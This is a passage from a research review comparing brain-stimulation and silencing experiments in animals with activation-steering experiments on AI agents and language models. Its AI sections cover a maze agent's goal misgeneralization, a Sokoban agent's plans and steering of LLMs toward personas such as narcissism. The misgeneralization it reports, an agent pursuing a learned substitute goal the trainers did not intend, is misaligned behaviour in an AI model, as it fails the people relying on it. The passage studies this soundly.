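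With the same fitting method, the median shift was 0.42 here and 0.22 in an earlier experiment where monkeys judged depth alone. Krug and colleagues suggest that fewer neurons encode the combination of motion and depth than depth alone, so the current reaches a larger share of the neurons useful for the task. If so, the equivalent stimulus depends on how many other neurons contribute to the decision, as well as on what the stimulated neurons do.

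The effect of stimulation also depends on the reward the animal expects. In *Reward modulates the effect of visual cortical microstimulation on perceptual decisions*, Cicmil, Cumming and colleagues (2015) varied the reward for a correct answer in the cylinder task. At one site, stimulation had the same effect on choices as 0.027 degrees of disparity when the reward was small and 0.019 degrees when it was large. Across 28 sites, the median was 0.0093 degrees with the small reward and 0.0064 degrees with the large one.

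Cicmil and colleagues explain this with a model in which the monkey adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a bound. In simplified form, the model gives

log-odds of the preferred choice = 2b(w · x + s),

where x is the disparity, w is how sensitive the visual neurons are to it, s is the evidence that the current adds, and b is the distance to the bound. The slope is 2bw and the equivalent stimulus is s/w. Moving the bound farther away makes the curve steeper but leaves the equivalent stimulus unchanged. Greater visual sensitivity makes the curve steeper and the equivalent stimulus smaller.

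With larger rewards, the fitted sensitivity w rose by 38% in one monkey and 80% in the other, while the distance b fell by 21% and 38%. In the simplified formula, these changes nearly cancel, so the slope of the choice curve rises by only about 10% in each monkey, but the equivalent stimulus falls by 28% and 45%. Stimulation can therefore reveal a change in sensitivity that is hard to see in the ordinary choice curve.

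This conclusion assumes that s stays the same. If the current added less evidence when the reward was large, the equivalent stimulus would shrink in the same way. The choice curves alone cannot separate this from a rise in w, because the shift gives only the ratio s/w.

Alternatively, the monkeys may have noticed the current and corrected for it more carefully when the reward was larger. To test this, the researchers replaced the current with a real change in disparity for one monkey, and turned the dots from black to white whenever they added it. They rewarded the monkey as if the added disparity were not there. After 45,000 training trials, its curve still shifted, and the size of the reward had no significant effect on the shift.

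### Does the animal treat the current as real motion?

We can state an effect in units of motion even if the animal doesn't respond to it as motion. Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues therefore measured a second behaviour in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision* (2014). On some trials, the monkey could opt out by choosing a third target that always gave a small reward. Monkeys opted out most often when the motion was weak, so the opt-out rate plotted against motion was bell-shaped, with its peak near the switch point.

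If the current acts like extra motion, the bell should move sideways with the choice curve. If it affects only the final eye movement, the bell should stay where it is. If it confuses the monkey, the monkey should opt out more often overall.

The electrical current shifted the bell-shaped curve of how often the monkeys opted out. They opted out less when the current pushed their choices toward the direction of motion on the screen and more when it pushed them the opposite way. Across 63 sites, the shifts in the choice and opt-out curves had a correlation of 0.87, and the monkeys did not opt out more often overall.

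Fetsch and colleagues also predicted quantitatively how the monkeys would judge direction under stimulation. To do this, they fitted an accumulation model to the unstimulated trials, then estimated the effect of the current using only the opt-out choices on stimulated trials. The predicted curves captured the observed shift. This is stronger evidence than a shift in the expected direction alone, because they estimated the size of the effect from one behaviour and tested it on another.

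The current's effects differed from those of real motion in two ways. The current made the choice curve about 17% shallower, a loss of sensitivity also found by Salzman, Murasugi and colleagues (1992) in *Microstimulation in visual area MT*. It also slightly lowered the peak of the opt-out curve, which adding real motion to the display did not do. Fetsch and colleagues account for both differences by assuming that the current adds a little noise as well as evidence.

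They also checked that the opt-out measure could detect a loss of confidence. At eight sites they raised the current from 7.5 to 75 microamperes, which excites neurons with many different preferred directions. The monkeys became less sensitive to motion, and the share of sure bets rose from 45% to 49%.

These results make it unlikely that the effect was only a push on the eye movement, but they don't show exactly where the extra evidence enters. An offset added to the running total of evidence would also move both curves if the monkey used that total for its choice and its confidence.

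### Choosing between goods

Unlike the motion task, which has a correct answer, a choice between juices depends on what the animal wants, so it is closer to a choice between goals. The relevant area for these choices is the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, where some neurons encode the values of the offers and others encode which juice the monkey chooses.

In their earlier experiments, Ballesta and colleagues stimulated this area while monkeys saw two juice offers one after the other. Currents of 25 microamperes or more biased the choices. One bias depended on the range of amounts on offer, and another on the order of the offers. The researchers concluded that the current had changed the values of the offers by exciting neurons that encode them. At 125 microamperes, stimulation during the second offer also made choices more variable. But a current that strong can spread to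 nearby nerve fibres, so the effect might have come from elsewhere in the brain.

In 2022 the researchers therefore used only 5 to 15 microamperes. As described earlier, these currents made the curve shallower when delivered during the second offer, but changed the relative value of the juices little. The monkeys did not make more errors, respond more slowly, or favour one side or repeat earlier choices more often, which counts against a general loss of motivation.

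The effect of stimulation thus depends on its strength, in ways that differ between brain areas. In MT, currents of about 10 microamperes shift the curve, while currents of 40 or more make choices more variable, probably because they reach neurons with opposite preferences. In the orbitofrontal cortex, the weakest currents flattened the curve without shifting it, and stronger ones shifted it. A researcher who tried only one strength in each area could misjudge what the area does.

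Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex has produced conflicting results. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) let six rats choose between different numbers of flavoured pellets. They used light to silence the medial part of the area from the start of a trial until the rat chose. If this part assigns values to the flavours, silencing it should make the rats care only about the number of pellets and switch flavours when the numbers are equal.

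The switch point rose by only 0.3%, from an average ratio of about 1.65 to 1. The 95% confidence interval was about 10.6% either side, too narrow to include a shift to equal numbers. The slope did not change significantly either. In the sessions with stronger preferences, where the average ratio was about 2 to 1, the researchers again found no significant effect.

The silencing worked, since in the same rats it disrupted behaviour on a task where each reward takes more effort than the last. Earlier work had shown that this area matters for that task. The group had also silenced the lateral part of the area in the pellet task, again without changing choices. They suggest that several brain circuits can support these decisions in parallel, so the rat can still choose normally when one is silenced.

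In mice, however, silencing the lateral part made relative values erratic and choices more variable. Kuwabara and colleagues silenced it by using light to activate neurons that inhibit their neighbours, and saw both effects in all seven mice. The same light had no noticeable effect in three control mice without the protein that makes those neurons respond to light, so the mice weren't just reacting to seeing it.

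The relative value rose in some sessions and fell in others, so averaging the shifts could have hidden a large disruption. The researchers detected the disruption by comparing the spread of relative values with and without silencing. The same comparison would help with any intervention that makes an agent's switch point unstable without moving it consistently in one direction.

It's unclear why the rats and mice differed. Kuwabara and colleagues suggest that small differences between tasks may lead animals to make these decisions in different ways. The rats chose between symbols on touchscreens, whereas the mice had their heads held still and chose by smell. The silencing methods also differed. Activating inhibitory neurons, as was done in the mice, often shuts an area down more completely, so the rats might have had enough activity left to choose normally.

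### When silencing has no effect

A similar dispute concerns the role of the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) in decisions about motion. Activity in LIP builds up while a monkey watches moving dots, as a running total of the evidence would. Stimulating LIP influences which direction the monkey chooses and how long it takes to decide. Both findings suggest that LIP helps make the decision.

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) injected a drug that silences neurons into two areas of the monkey brain, MT and LIP. Silencing MT badly impaired the monkeys' motion judgments. Silencing LIP had no measurable effect on those judgments, although it influenced where the monkeys looked in a task where they could choose freely. The lack of effect on motion judgments was stable across trials and sessions, which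 the researchers took as evidence against several forms of compensation by other areas.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two timescales*. They silenced LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys and found clear biases in the monkeys' decisions. The biases faded both within and across sessions, even though the neurons were still silent. This suggests that other areas can take over, and that testing too late may show no effect.

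The effects of damage to MT can be similarly misleading. After Newsome and colleagues destroyed 2 to 3 square millimetres of MT in one monkey, it needed three to eight times as much coherent motion to judge direction in the affected half of its visual field. Its judgments in the other half were normal, and so was its ability to see the orientation of stationary patterns. With daily practice, it recovered completely within a week. Another monkey, which lost all of MT on one side, improved but never fully recovered. A researcher who first tested the monkey with the small lesion a week after the injury might have concluded that MT played no part in the task.

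An invented example shows how stimulation can have a predictable effect when silencing has none. Suppose two areas each carry the same evidence x, and the animal computes

log-odds = 0.25x₁ + 0.25x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are the readings from the two areas. Normally both equal x, so the slope is 0.5 and the switch point is 0. Stimulation that adds 4 to the first area raises the log-odds by 1 and moves the switch point by two steps. Silencing the first area halves the slope to 0.25. But if the animal then doubles the weight it gives to the second area, the curve returns to exactly where it was.

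The first area did contribute to the original choices, but the animal could also make decisions without it. The shift under stimulation shows that a signal added there can affect the decision, but not how much the decision normally depends on that area or whether another area carries the same information. In other cases, the added signal might travel a route the animal rarely uses, so silencing the area would have no effect even before the animal had time to adapt.

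Combining the methods helps, provided the researcher measures the effects of silencing soon after it begins and confirms that the silencing worked. The MT evidence is strong partly because it combines recording, damage and stimulation. Recordings show that MT neurons carry enough information for the task. For 76% of the 60 neurons that Newsome and colleagues tested, the threshold was within a factor of two of the monkey's. Damage to MT impairs judgments of motion, and stimulation biases them in the direction that the stimulated neurons prefer. Damage alone would not have ruled out that MT only keeps another area active and that the direction signals lie elsewhere.

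A failed attempt to shift the curve is also hard to interpret. Cicmil and Krug map the areas of visual cortex where researchers have tried to bias monkeys' decisions with stimulation, including some where it did not work. In people, stimulating the higher visual areas often produces no sensation, or only a simple spot of light. Cicmil and Krug suggest that these areas may use complex patterns of activity that current from a single electrode cannot reproduce. Stimulation may therefore fail at a site whose neurons the animal does use, because it does not resemble any signal they normally send.

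## Can goal vectors change which goal a maze agent pursues?

An experimenter can read and set every number inside an artificial network and then rerun exactly the same trial, which no one can do with a monkey. In 2023 Mini and colleagues used this access to study the maze agent described earlier, which sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Their study started the work on changing which goal a trained agent pursues by adding vectors to its activations.

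The agent is a network with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and assigns a probability to each of five actions: moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. It has no memory, so each decision depends only on the current picture. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 of these agents, varying the size of the top-right region that could contain the cheese. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the agent trained with a five-by-five-square region.

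An agent that went to the top-right corner and stopped would often have missed cheese a few squares away, so pursuing the corner would not have earned the same training reward as pursuing the cheese. Mini and colleagues make this point in the discussion of their first write-up. They conclude that the agent learned several goals that control its behavior in different situations, and that some of these would not have earned the full training reward on their own. In some mazes, the agent ends up at neither the cheese nor the corner.

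### When does the agent go to the cheese?

The researchers ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the training region. These mazes contain no loops, so only one direct route joins any two squares.

The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so someone who always predicted "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time on mazes it had not seen, which removes about 38% of the errors. The distances were

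- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square,
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The agent was less likely to go to the cheese when any of these was larger. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most for the predictions. Removing it lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point.

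Mini and colleagues were especially interested in the straight-line distance to the cheese, because an agent that had simply learned to collect rewards quickly should choose based on how far it has to walk, not how close the cheese looks. Straight-line distance still helped to predict the choice after they accounted for the number of steps, so they concluded that seeing cheese nearby draws the agent towards it. The evidence is fairly weak, because the two distances have a correlation of 0.886. The coefficient on straight-line distance is negative in the regression on three distances but positive in an earlier one on six. Among 13 agents with different training regions, the coefficient was zero for three and positive for one.

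The evidence that walking distance matters is stronger, because the researchers also varied it alone. They tested only two path lengths, using two mazes with the same straight-line distances but a longer path to the cheese in one. The agent was far less likely to pursue the cheese when the path was longer.

The regression doesn't provide the missing switch point, because its coefficients must apply to rescaled distances. If the distances were in squares, the formula would predict a chance of reaching the cheese below 1% in every maze they kept.

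### Channels that track the cheese

Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called *channels*, and each position in a channel corresponds to a part of the maze. In channel 55, the activations are positive near the cheese and mostly negative elsewhere, and the positive patch moves with the cheese. Mini and colleagues looked through all 128 channels and found 11 like this.

To test whether the agent uses these channels, the researchers replaced their activations with those from another maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The difference suggests that the channels influence the choice mainly through the cheese's position, although the 11% suggests that they also carry other information.

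A second test compared them with 11 other channels chosen at random. This time the researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position made a clear difference only for the cheese-tracking channels. But if these channels carried only that position, the 0.88% should have been close to zero. Instead, it was larger than the figure for the random channels. Mini and colleagues suspect they had picked channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour.

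They also edited the channels by hand. Setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, about nine times its usual value near the cheese, often made the agent walk to the corresponding place in the maze and ignore the real cheese. They chose 5.5 by trying different values on one maze.

To measure how well this works, the researchers removed the cheese, targeted each open square in turn and took the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path, which gives a typical probability per move. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Because these figures are per move, the chance of following a whole path without a detour is much lower. If every move on a ten-step path has a probability of 0.647, that chance is 1.3%.

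The edit worked best for targets near the agent's usual route to the top right. In the online discussion, one of the researchers guessed, without calculating the rates, that it would succeed about half the time for the top left corner and 14% of the time for the bottom right. Putting real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits did, so the network probably tracks the cheese in other ways that the researchers didn't find.

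### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The edits so far change where the agent goes by marking a place. Mini and colleagues also built a vector for each goal to try to change how strongly the agent pursued it.

They computed the *cheese vector*, described earlier, with the agent on its starting square:

cheese vector = h(cheese) − h(no cheese).

For the *top-right vector*, they edited the maze instead, opening a path to the extreme top right corner of the picture:

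top-right vector = h(open path) − h(original maze).

This uses an observation by Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, that the agent heads for the top right more often when it can get closer to the extreme corner. The formula in the paper's main text reverses the subtraction, but the appendix gives the order used here. Turner, who supervised the project, says in a follow-up post that the cheese is in the same place in both mazes.

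The researchers computed each vector once, on the starting square, and then added it, scaled by m, at every step. They tested the effects at the decision squares of 100 mazes. Subtracting the cheese vector lowered the median probability of moving towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03, while adding it had no effect. Adding the top-right vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it had no effect.

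Some algebra helps to explain this pattern. On the starting square, where the researchers recorded the vectors, steering produces these activations:

| Vector | m = +1 | m = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese vector | 2h(cheese) − h(no cheese): no effect | h(no cheese): much less cheese-seeking |
| Top-right vector | h(open path): more corner-seeking | 2h(original maze) − h(open path): no effect |

In both cases, the direction that works gives the network activations it would compute for a real maze, while the direction that fails gives it activations that may not correspond to any maze. This suggests that the successful interventions work much like editing the picture of the maze, although the match is exact only on the starting square, because the vector stays the same while the agent moves.

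A ceiling effect does not fully explain the asymmetry, because the agent often ignores the cheese, which left plenty of room for an increase. The fall from 0.81 to 0.03 is a change of about 4.9 in log-odds. If adding the cheese vector had an equal and opposite effect, it would raise a 0.10 probability of moving towards the cheese to 0.94.

Turner also tried different strengths, m, of the top-right vector in one maze. At m = 0.5 the effect was minor, and at m = 1 the corner attracted the agent strongly. Increasing m to 5 or 10 added little, and at 20 the agent tended to move down or left, away from the corner. The effect is not proportional to m over this range, so one couldn't calculate a shift at m = 5 from the result at m = 1.

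Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector made the agent both ignore the cheese and go to the corner, at least in the examples the researchers showed.

Turner then checked whether the cheese vector would work in the other 14 agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Before looking, he gave an 80% probability that subtracting it would visibly reduce cheese-seeking in at least 7 of them, and it did so in nearly all. It had nothing to reduce in the agent trained with the cheese always in the same square, which never went out of its way for cheese, and the result was ambiguous for the agent trained with the cheese in a two-by-two region. Turner predicted only the direction of the effect, and he judged the results by eye. In the agent trained with a six-by-six region, adding the vector did increase cheese-seeking in one maze, so the asymmetry between adding and subtracting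 doesn't hold everywhere.

### Does the cheese vector hide the cheese or make it less attractive?

Mini and colleagues first thought the cheese vector might represent a general motivation to get cheese, in which case adding it should have made the agent pursue cheese more. Grietzer suggested instead that the vector affects whether the network detects cheese in a particular place. Subtracting it would then stop the network from detecting the cheese, while adding it would only signal cheese the network already detects.

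If Grietzer is right that the vector hides cheese in one place, a vector from one maze should work in another only when the cheese is in about the same place, whereas a vector for general motivation should work wherever the cheese is. The vector did transfer to a maze with different walls and the cheese in the same position, and it had no effect in a maze where the cheese was elsewhere. In general, it worked only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Each number in a channel covers about one and a half squares of the maze, so two squares is close to the finest detail the channel's grid can represent.

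Mini and colleagues also compared subtracting the vector with removing the cheese. The agent behaved in essentially the same way in two of the mazes they show and differently in a third, so they describe hiding the cheese as an important approximation to what the vector does, but not a full explanation.

The same idea may explain the top-right vector. On this view, adding the vector adds a signal for a path to the extreme corner, and subtracting it changes nothing because there was no such signal to remove. Mini and colleagues suggest instead that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner, and that the vector raises this priority. One of Turner's examples seems to favour the first explanation. When he took the vector from a very small maze and added it in a larger one, the agent went to the centre. Small mazes sit in the middle of the picture, surrounded by walls, so the small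 maze's top-right corner was also near the centre. The vector may have marked that place, although one example isn't enough to be sure.

The transfer test rules out a single, general motivation for cheese, but the network could still contain a map of how attractive each square is, with a high value where the cheese lies. A vector that lowered this value would also work only for cheese in the same place. To test whether the vector hides the cheese or makes it less attractive, one would need an agent that also uses the cheese's position for something else, such as avoiding a trap that is always next to the cheese. The agent should start walking into the trap if the vector hides the cheese, but should still avoid the trap if the vector makes the cheese less attractive.

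In the online discussion, a reader questioned why the researchers called channel 55 part of the agent's motivation when it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. One researcher replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for the part of the computation that draws the agent to a target, including finding the target. Another said that different cheese-tracking channels seem to push the agent toward the cheese under slightly different conditions. The reader answered that editing beliefs would not reliably control a smarter agent with more complicated plans, and the researchers agreed.

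The broad definition is consistent, but it treats an agent that cannot see the cheese the same as one that sees it and doesn't want it. In a sweep, the first agent's behavior would not depend on how far away the cheese is, while the second might still go to the cheese if it were close enough.

### A sweep for the maze agent

Mini and colleagues measured action probabilities at decision squares but did not fit choice curves over distance, so their results show that the vectors change how often the agent heads for each goal, but not whether the vectors move a switch point.

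A suitable sweep would lengthen only the path from the decision square to the cheese, by adding bends, and leave the agent's start, the decision square, the cheese and the corner in place. This keeps the straight-line distances between these four positions fixed. The path length can change only by an even number of steps, because the paths between any two squares on a grid are either all odd or all even in length. Because the cheese stays in place, the experimenter can also compute the cheese vector at one path length and use it at all the others.

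At each length, she would read the probabilities of moving towards the cheese and towards the corner from the network's output. She would repeat this for many starting mazes where the path to the cheese begins in different directions, since the agent may simply tend to move up or right. She would also record the probabilities of the other three actions to check that steering hadn't made the agent incoherent.

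The most useful strengths lie between m = −1 and m = 0, because adding the cheese vector seems to do nothing. Suppose that the log-odds of choosing the corner are 2 − (6 − 0.5x), where x is the number of steps to the cheese, 2 is the pull of the corner and 6 − 0.5x is the pull of the cheese. Without steering, the switch point is 8 steps. The vector might reduce the pull of the cheese by a fixed amount, or it might gradually hide the cheese, shrinking its whole pull in proportion:

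| Steering strength | Pull reduced by a fixed amount | Cheese gradually hidden |
|---|---|---|
| m = 0 | Switch point 8, slope 0.5 | Switch point 8, slope 0.5 |
| m = −0.5 | Switch point 4, slope 0.5 | Switch point 4, slope 0.25 |
| m = −1 | Switch point 0, slope 0.5 | Flat curve, corner chosen 88% of the time |

At m = −0.5 the switch point is the same in both columns, so the experimenter has to compare the slopes. At m = −1 the difference is much clearer, because an agent that can't see the cheese does not respond to its distance at all. She can also run the same mazes with no cheese, and the results should match if the vector hides the cheese completely.

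The network may instead represent the cheese only as present or absent. In that case, the curve might stay in place as m falls and then suddenly become flat. The lack of any effect at m = +1 makes this a serious possibility.

The experimenter also needs a comparison vector. Mini and colleagues tried adding random numbers of about the same size as those in the cheese vector, and this made the agent's behaviour incoherent, which shows that the cheese vector's effect is more specific than general damage. A better comparison for the sweep would be a cheese vector from a maze with the cheese far away, which has a similar structure but should not move the curve.

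Other trained agents might suit this kind of test better than the cheese agent, which always has one of its goals in the same corner. For example, Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places. Its candidate goals are a colour and a shape, so an experimenter could offer it a yellow object of another shape and a line of another colour, and vary the distance to each.

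More recently, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a new version of the maze, called Cheese in the Corner, to study training methods that reduce goal misgeneralization. They credit Hubinger in 2019 with the original idea of a navigation task where the substitute goal is a location. Their mazes are all the same size, which would avoid the problem of vectors from small mazes pointing to the wrong place in large ones. But they place the wall blocks at random, so there can be several routes to the cheese. An experimenter would have to choose layouts where the routes to the two goals split at one point.

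### Changing a plan in Sokoban

Researchers can redirect an agent without changing its goal. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so planning ahead helps.

Each of the three layers in the agent's network keeps a memory of 32 numbers for every square of the board. The researchers trained linear probes to predict from a square's numbers whether the agent would later step onto that square and, if so, from which direction. Other probes predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and which way. The predictions for all the squares form a map of the agent's plan.

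To test whether the agent uses this plan, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route to the same result. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" on the squares of the short route and, at the start of the long route, the vector for moving in that direction. They counted an attempt as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

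They tested 200 levels in which the agent itself had two routes and 200 in which a box did. The comparison used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length:

| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
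| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors did better than the random ones in every case. The random vectors sometimes worked, perhaps because disturbing the short route can be enough to stop the agent from taking it. Their success rates varied widely between the five sets the researchers tried, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the plan read out by the probes also changed from the old route to the new one after the edit.

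The edits changed how the agent reached its goal, but the boxes still ended up on the targets. Bush and colleagues even used such edits to guide the agent towards solutions in levels it could not normally solve. An edit to the goal should instead change which outcome the agent works towards, and the agent should find new routes to that outcome when the old ones are blocked.

Steering could also move a switch point by changing the agent's plan without changing its goal. Suppose an experimenter varied the length of a short route while keeping a long one fixed. Adding the vector for "never" to the short route might make the agent switch to the long route earlier, by an amount predictable from the steering strength, but the agent would still be trying to put the boxes on the targets. A sweep can reveal a change of goal only if the two options lead to different outcomes, as going to the cheese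 and going to the corner do.

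## Can the new switch point be calculated in advance?

Mini and colleagues had no formula for how far a vector would move a switch point. Bigelow and colleagues (2025, revised March 2026) derived one for language models and tested it at steering strengths they had left out of the fit.

The models answered questionnaires about personality and outlook. For each question, the model read a statement and answered Yes or No to whether it would say it. A *persona* is a character with one marked trait, such as narcissism or the belief that life has no meaning, and a fixed answer to every question in its set. Each prompt contained between 0 and 128 questions with the persona's answers, followed by a new question for the model to answer. Language models can pick up patterns from such examples without any change to their weights, which is called *in-context learning*.

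The swept feature is therefore the number of examples, N, and the switch point is N*. The main experiments used five personas that the models rarely match without examples but almost always match with 128.

The steering vector is the difference between the mean activations for questions followed by the persona's answer and those for questions followed by the other answer. The researchers added it at one layer, at 33 strengths between m = −10 and m = 10.

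### From Bayes' rule to the switch point

Bigelow and colleagues treat the model as if it were weighing two hypotheses: C, that the persona applies, and not-C, that it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds of C after the model has read the examples are

P(C)/P(not-C) × P(examples | C)/P(examples | not-C).

The first ratio is the prior odds, or how likely C was before any examples. The second is how much better C explains the examples. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-odds equal a constant b (the logarithm of the prior odds) plus the evidence from the examples. For a persona the model rarely matches on its own, b is negative.

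Every example agrees with the persona, so every example counts towards C. If they all counted equally, the evidence would be proportional to N. But earlier studies had found that a language model's error on the nth example falls as a power of n, so the researchers assume diminishing returns. In their model the nth example adds A · n^(−d), with d between 0 and 1, and the total is approximately

A(1 + 2^(−d) + … + N^(−d)) ≈ (A/(1 − d)) · N^(1−d) = c · N^(1−d).

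With d = 0, all examples count the same. With d = 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N, so doubling it takes four times as many examples.

For steering, they assume that the later layers read how strongly the persona applies as a weighted sum of the activations. As in the additive model described earlier, steering then adds a · m to the log-odds, whatever the prompt. The full model is

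log-odds of the persona's answer = a · m + b + c · N^(1−d).

An earlier equation in the paper has the opposite signs because part of the derivation uses an S-shaped function that falls instead of rising. The researchers fitted the formula above.

The switch point is where the log-odds are zero:

N* = [−(a · m + b)/c]^(1/(1−d)).

If a · m + b is positive, the model already prefers the persona's answers with no examples, and there is no switch point.

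With the invented values a = 1, b = −4, c = 1 and d = 0.5, the log-odds are m − 4 + √N.

| Steering strength | Log-odds with no examples | Switch point N* | Slope there, against √N | Slope there, against N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = −1 | −5 | 25 | 1 | 0.10 |
| m = 0 | −4 | 16 | 1 | 0.13 |
| m = 1 | −3 | 9 | 1 | 0.17 |
| m = 2 | −2 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

Each extra unit of m lowers √N* by one, so the curves are parallel when we plot them against √N. When we plot them against N, the successive shifts shrink from nine examples to seven to five and the curves become steeper, so here too, whether the shift looks parallel depends on the axis.

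The switch point also measures the strength of steering in units of examples, much as Newsome and colleagues measured a current in units of motion. Here, steering at m = 1 has the same effect as seven examples.

Because of the exponent, small errors in the fitted numbers become larger errors in N*. If b were −4.4 instead of −4, the unsteered switch point would be about 19 examples instead of 16, so a 10% error in b produces a 21% error in the switch point. With d = 0.75, the same 10% error would produce a 46% error.

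### How accurate were the predictions?

For each number of examples, N, and each strength, the researchers drew 100 random sequences of examples, each with a random new question, and averaged the probability of the persona's answer. They fitted the formula to 29 of the strengths and 25 values of N, which gives 725 averages for each model and persona. Then they repeatedly left out two or three neighbouring strengths, fitted the formula's four numbers to the rest, and predicted the missing averages.

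| Model | Correlation for probabilities | Correlation for switch points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The formula also worked well beyond these three models and five personas. In the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which matches a persona after only a few examples, the correlation for probabilities was 0.98. For traits that models claim more readily, such as an interest in science, it was 0.87.

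In another test, the researchers asked the model to classify the sentiment of sentences from financial news, but the examples in the prompt swapped the meanings of the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative". The model needed many more examples to adopt the swapped labels than to adopt a persona. With a vector built from the difference between swapped and normal labels, the correlation was 0.96. The formula can therefore also work for tasks unrelated to personality and for choices among more than two words.

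The formula has only four adjustable numbers to fit 725 averages. It uses the same value of a for the effect of steering at every number of examples, so it would have fitted badly if steering had mattered much more with 30 examples in the prompt than with none.

The test is still easier than it sounds. Between m = −1 and m = 1, the strengths are only 0.1 apart, so when the researchers left out 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the fit still included 0.2 and 0.6. Almost any smooth curve would predict the missing values well. The formula had to predict beyond the data only at the two ends of the range. A correlation also doesn't reflect errors of scale, as with Sadeghi and Becker's predictions, and many of the 725 averages are near 100%, which makes them easy to predict.

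A harder test would use far less steering data. An unsteered sweep gives b, c and d, and a single steered measurement with no examples gives a. In the invented example, steering at m = 1 with no examples raises the probability of the persona's answer from 1.8% to 4.7%. The log-odds rise from −4 to −3, so a = 1, and the formula predicts a switch point of four examples at m = 2. If a later steered sweep confirmed that prediction, the researcher would have calculated the new switch point in advance.

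It would also help to fit a formula with a changed weight, in which steering makes each example count for more. In the invented example, doubling c moves the switch point from 16 to 4, exactly as m = 2 does, but the rest of the curve differs:

| Number of examples | No steering | Constant of 2 added | Weight of examples doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% | 2% |
| 4 | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 | 50% | 88% | 98% |

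If steering only changed the weight of the examples, it would do nothing in a prompt with no examples. Bigelow and colleagues found much the same S-shaped response to m at different numbers of examples, except where the answers were already close to 100%. This favours the explanation that steering adds a constant, though a direct comparison of the two fits would show how strongly.

### Where the formula fails

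The formula works only within a limited range of steering strengths (m). For psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism in Llama-3.1-8B, the effect of steering followed the predicted curve from m = −3 to m = 3. For moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning, it did so only from m = −1.5 to m = 1.5. At larger strengths, the probability of the persona's answer moved towards 50%, even with very many examples in the prompt. The researchers found these ranges by testing different strengths, and the formula does not predict them.

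A proof in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) may help to explain the drift. It shows that if m · v is added at every token of the prompt and m is very large, a language model's output stops depending on the prompt. This happens because the model rescales its activations to a standard size before it computes its output. When m · v is much larger than everything else in the activations, only the direction of v is left after rescaling.

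In Bigelow and colleagues' questionnaires, the persona's answer is Yes to half of the statements and No to the other half. A heavily steered model that says Yes 90% of the time, whatever the question, would match the persona 90% of the time on the first half and 10% on the second, which averages to 50%. A drift to chance agreement therefore doesn't have to mean that the model answers at random, but in either case there is no switch point left to predict.

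Steering had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such a model may represent the persona in a way that a single straight direction can't capture, that their method may have produced a poor vector, or that the model may have no representation of the persona to steer. In the other models, steering usually worked at only one or a few layers. The researchers tried every second layer at m = −1, 0 and 1, and ran the main experiments at the layer with the strongest effect.

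The predictions also concern averages over many prompts. Bigelow and colleagues say that the formula fits these averages better than it fits the raw data. The model might switch after five examples in one conversation and after thirty in another, depending on which questions came up. Predicting when it will switch in a particular conversation would require knowing how much the switch point varies between prompts, which the average curve doesn't show.

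### Does steering change a prior belief?

In a summary for general readers, Bigelow and colleagues describe the examples as evidence that builds up and steering as a nudge to the model's prior tendency. Their reason is that the effect of steering, like a prior, doesn't depend on the input. But the same formula allows other readings:

| Reading | How the log-odds divide up |
|---|---|
| Steering raises the prior | (b + a · m) + c · N^(1−d) |
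| Steering acts as a fixed amount of extra evidence | b + (c · N^(1−d) + a · m) |
| Steering lowers the criterion, θ, for giving the persona's answer | (b + θ) + c · N^(1−d) − (θ − a · m) |

All three add up to the same number for every m and N, so even perfect predictions could not favour one over the others.

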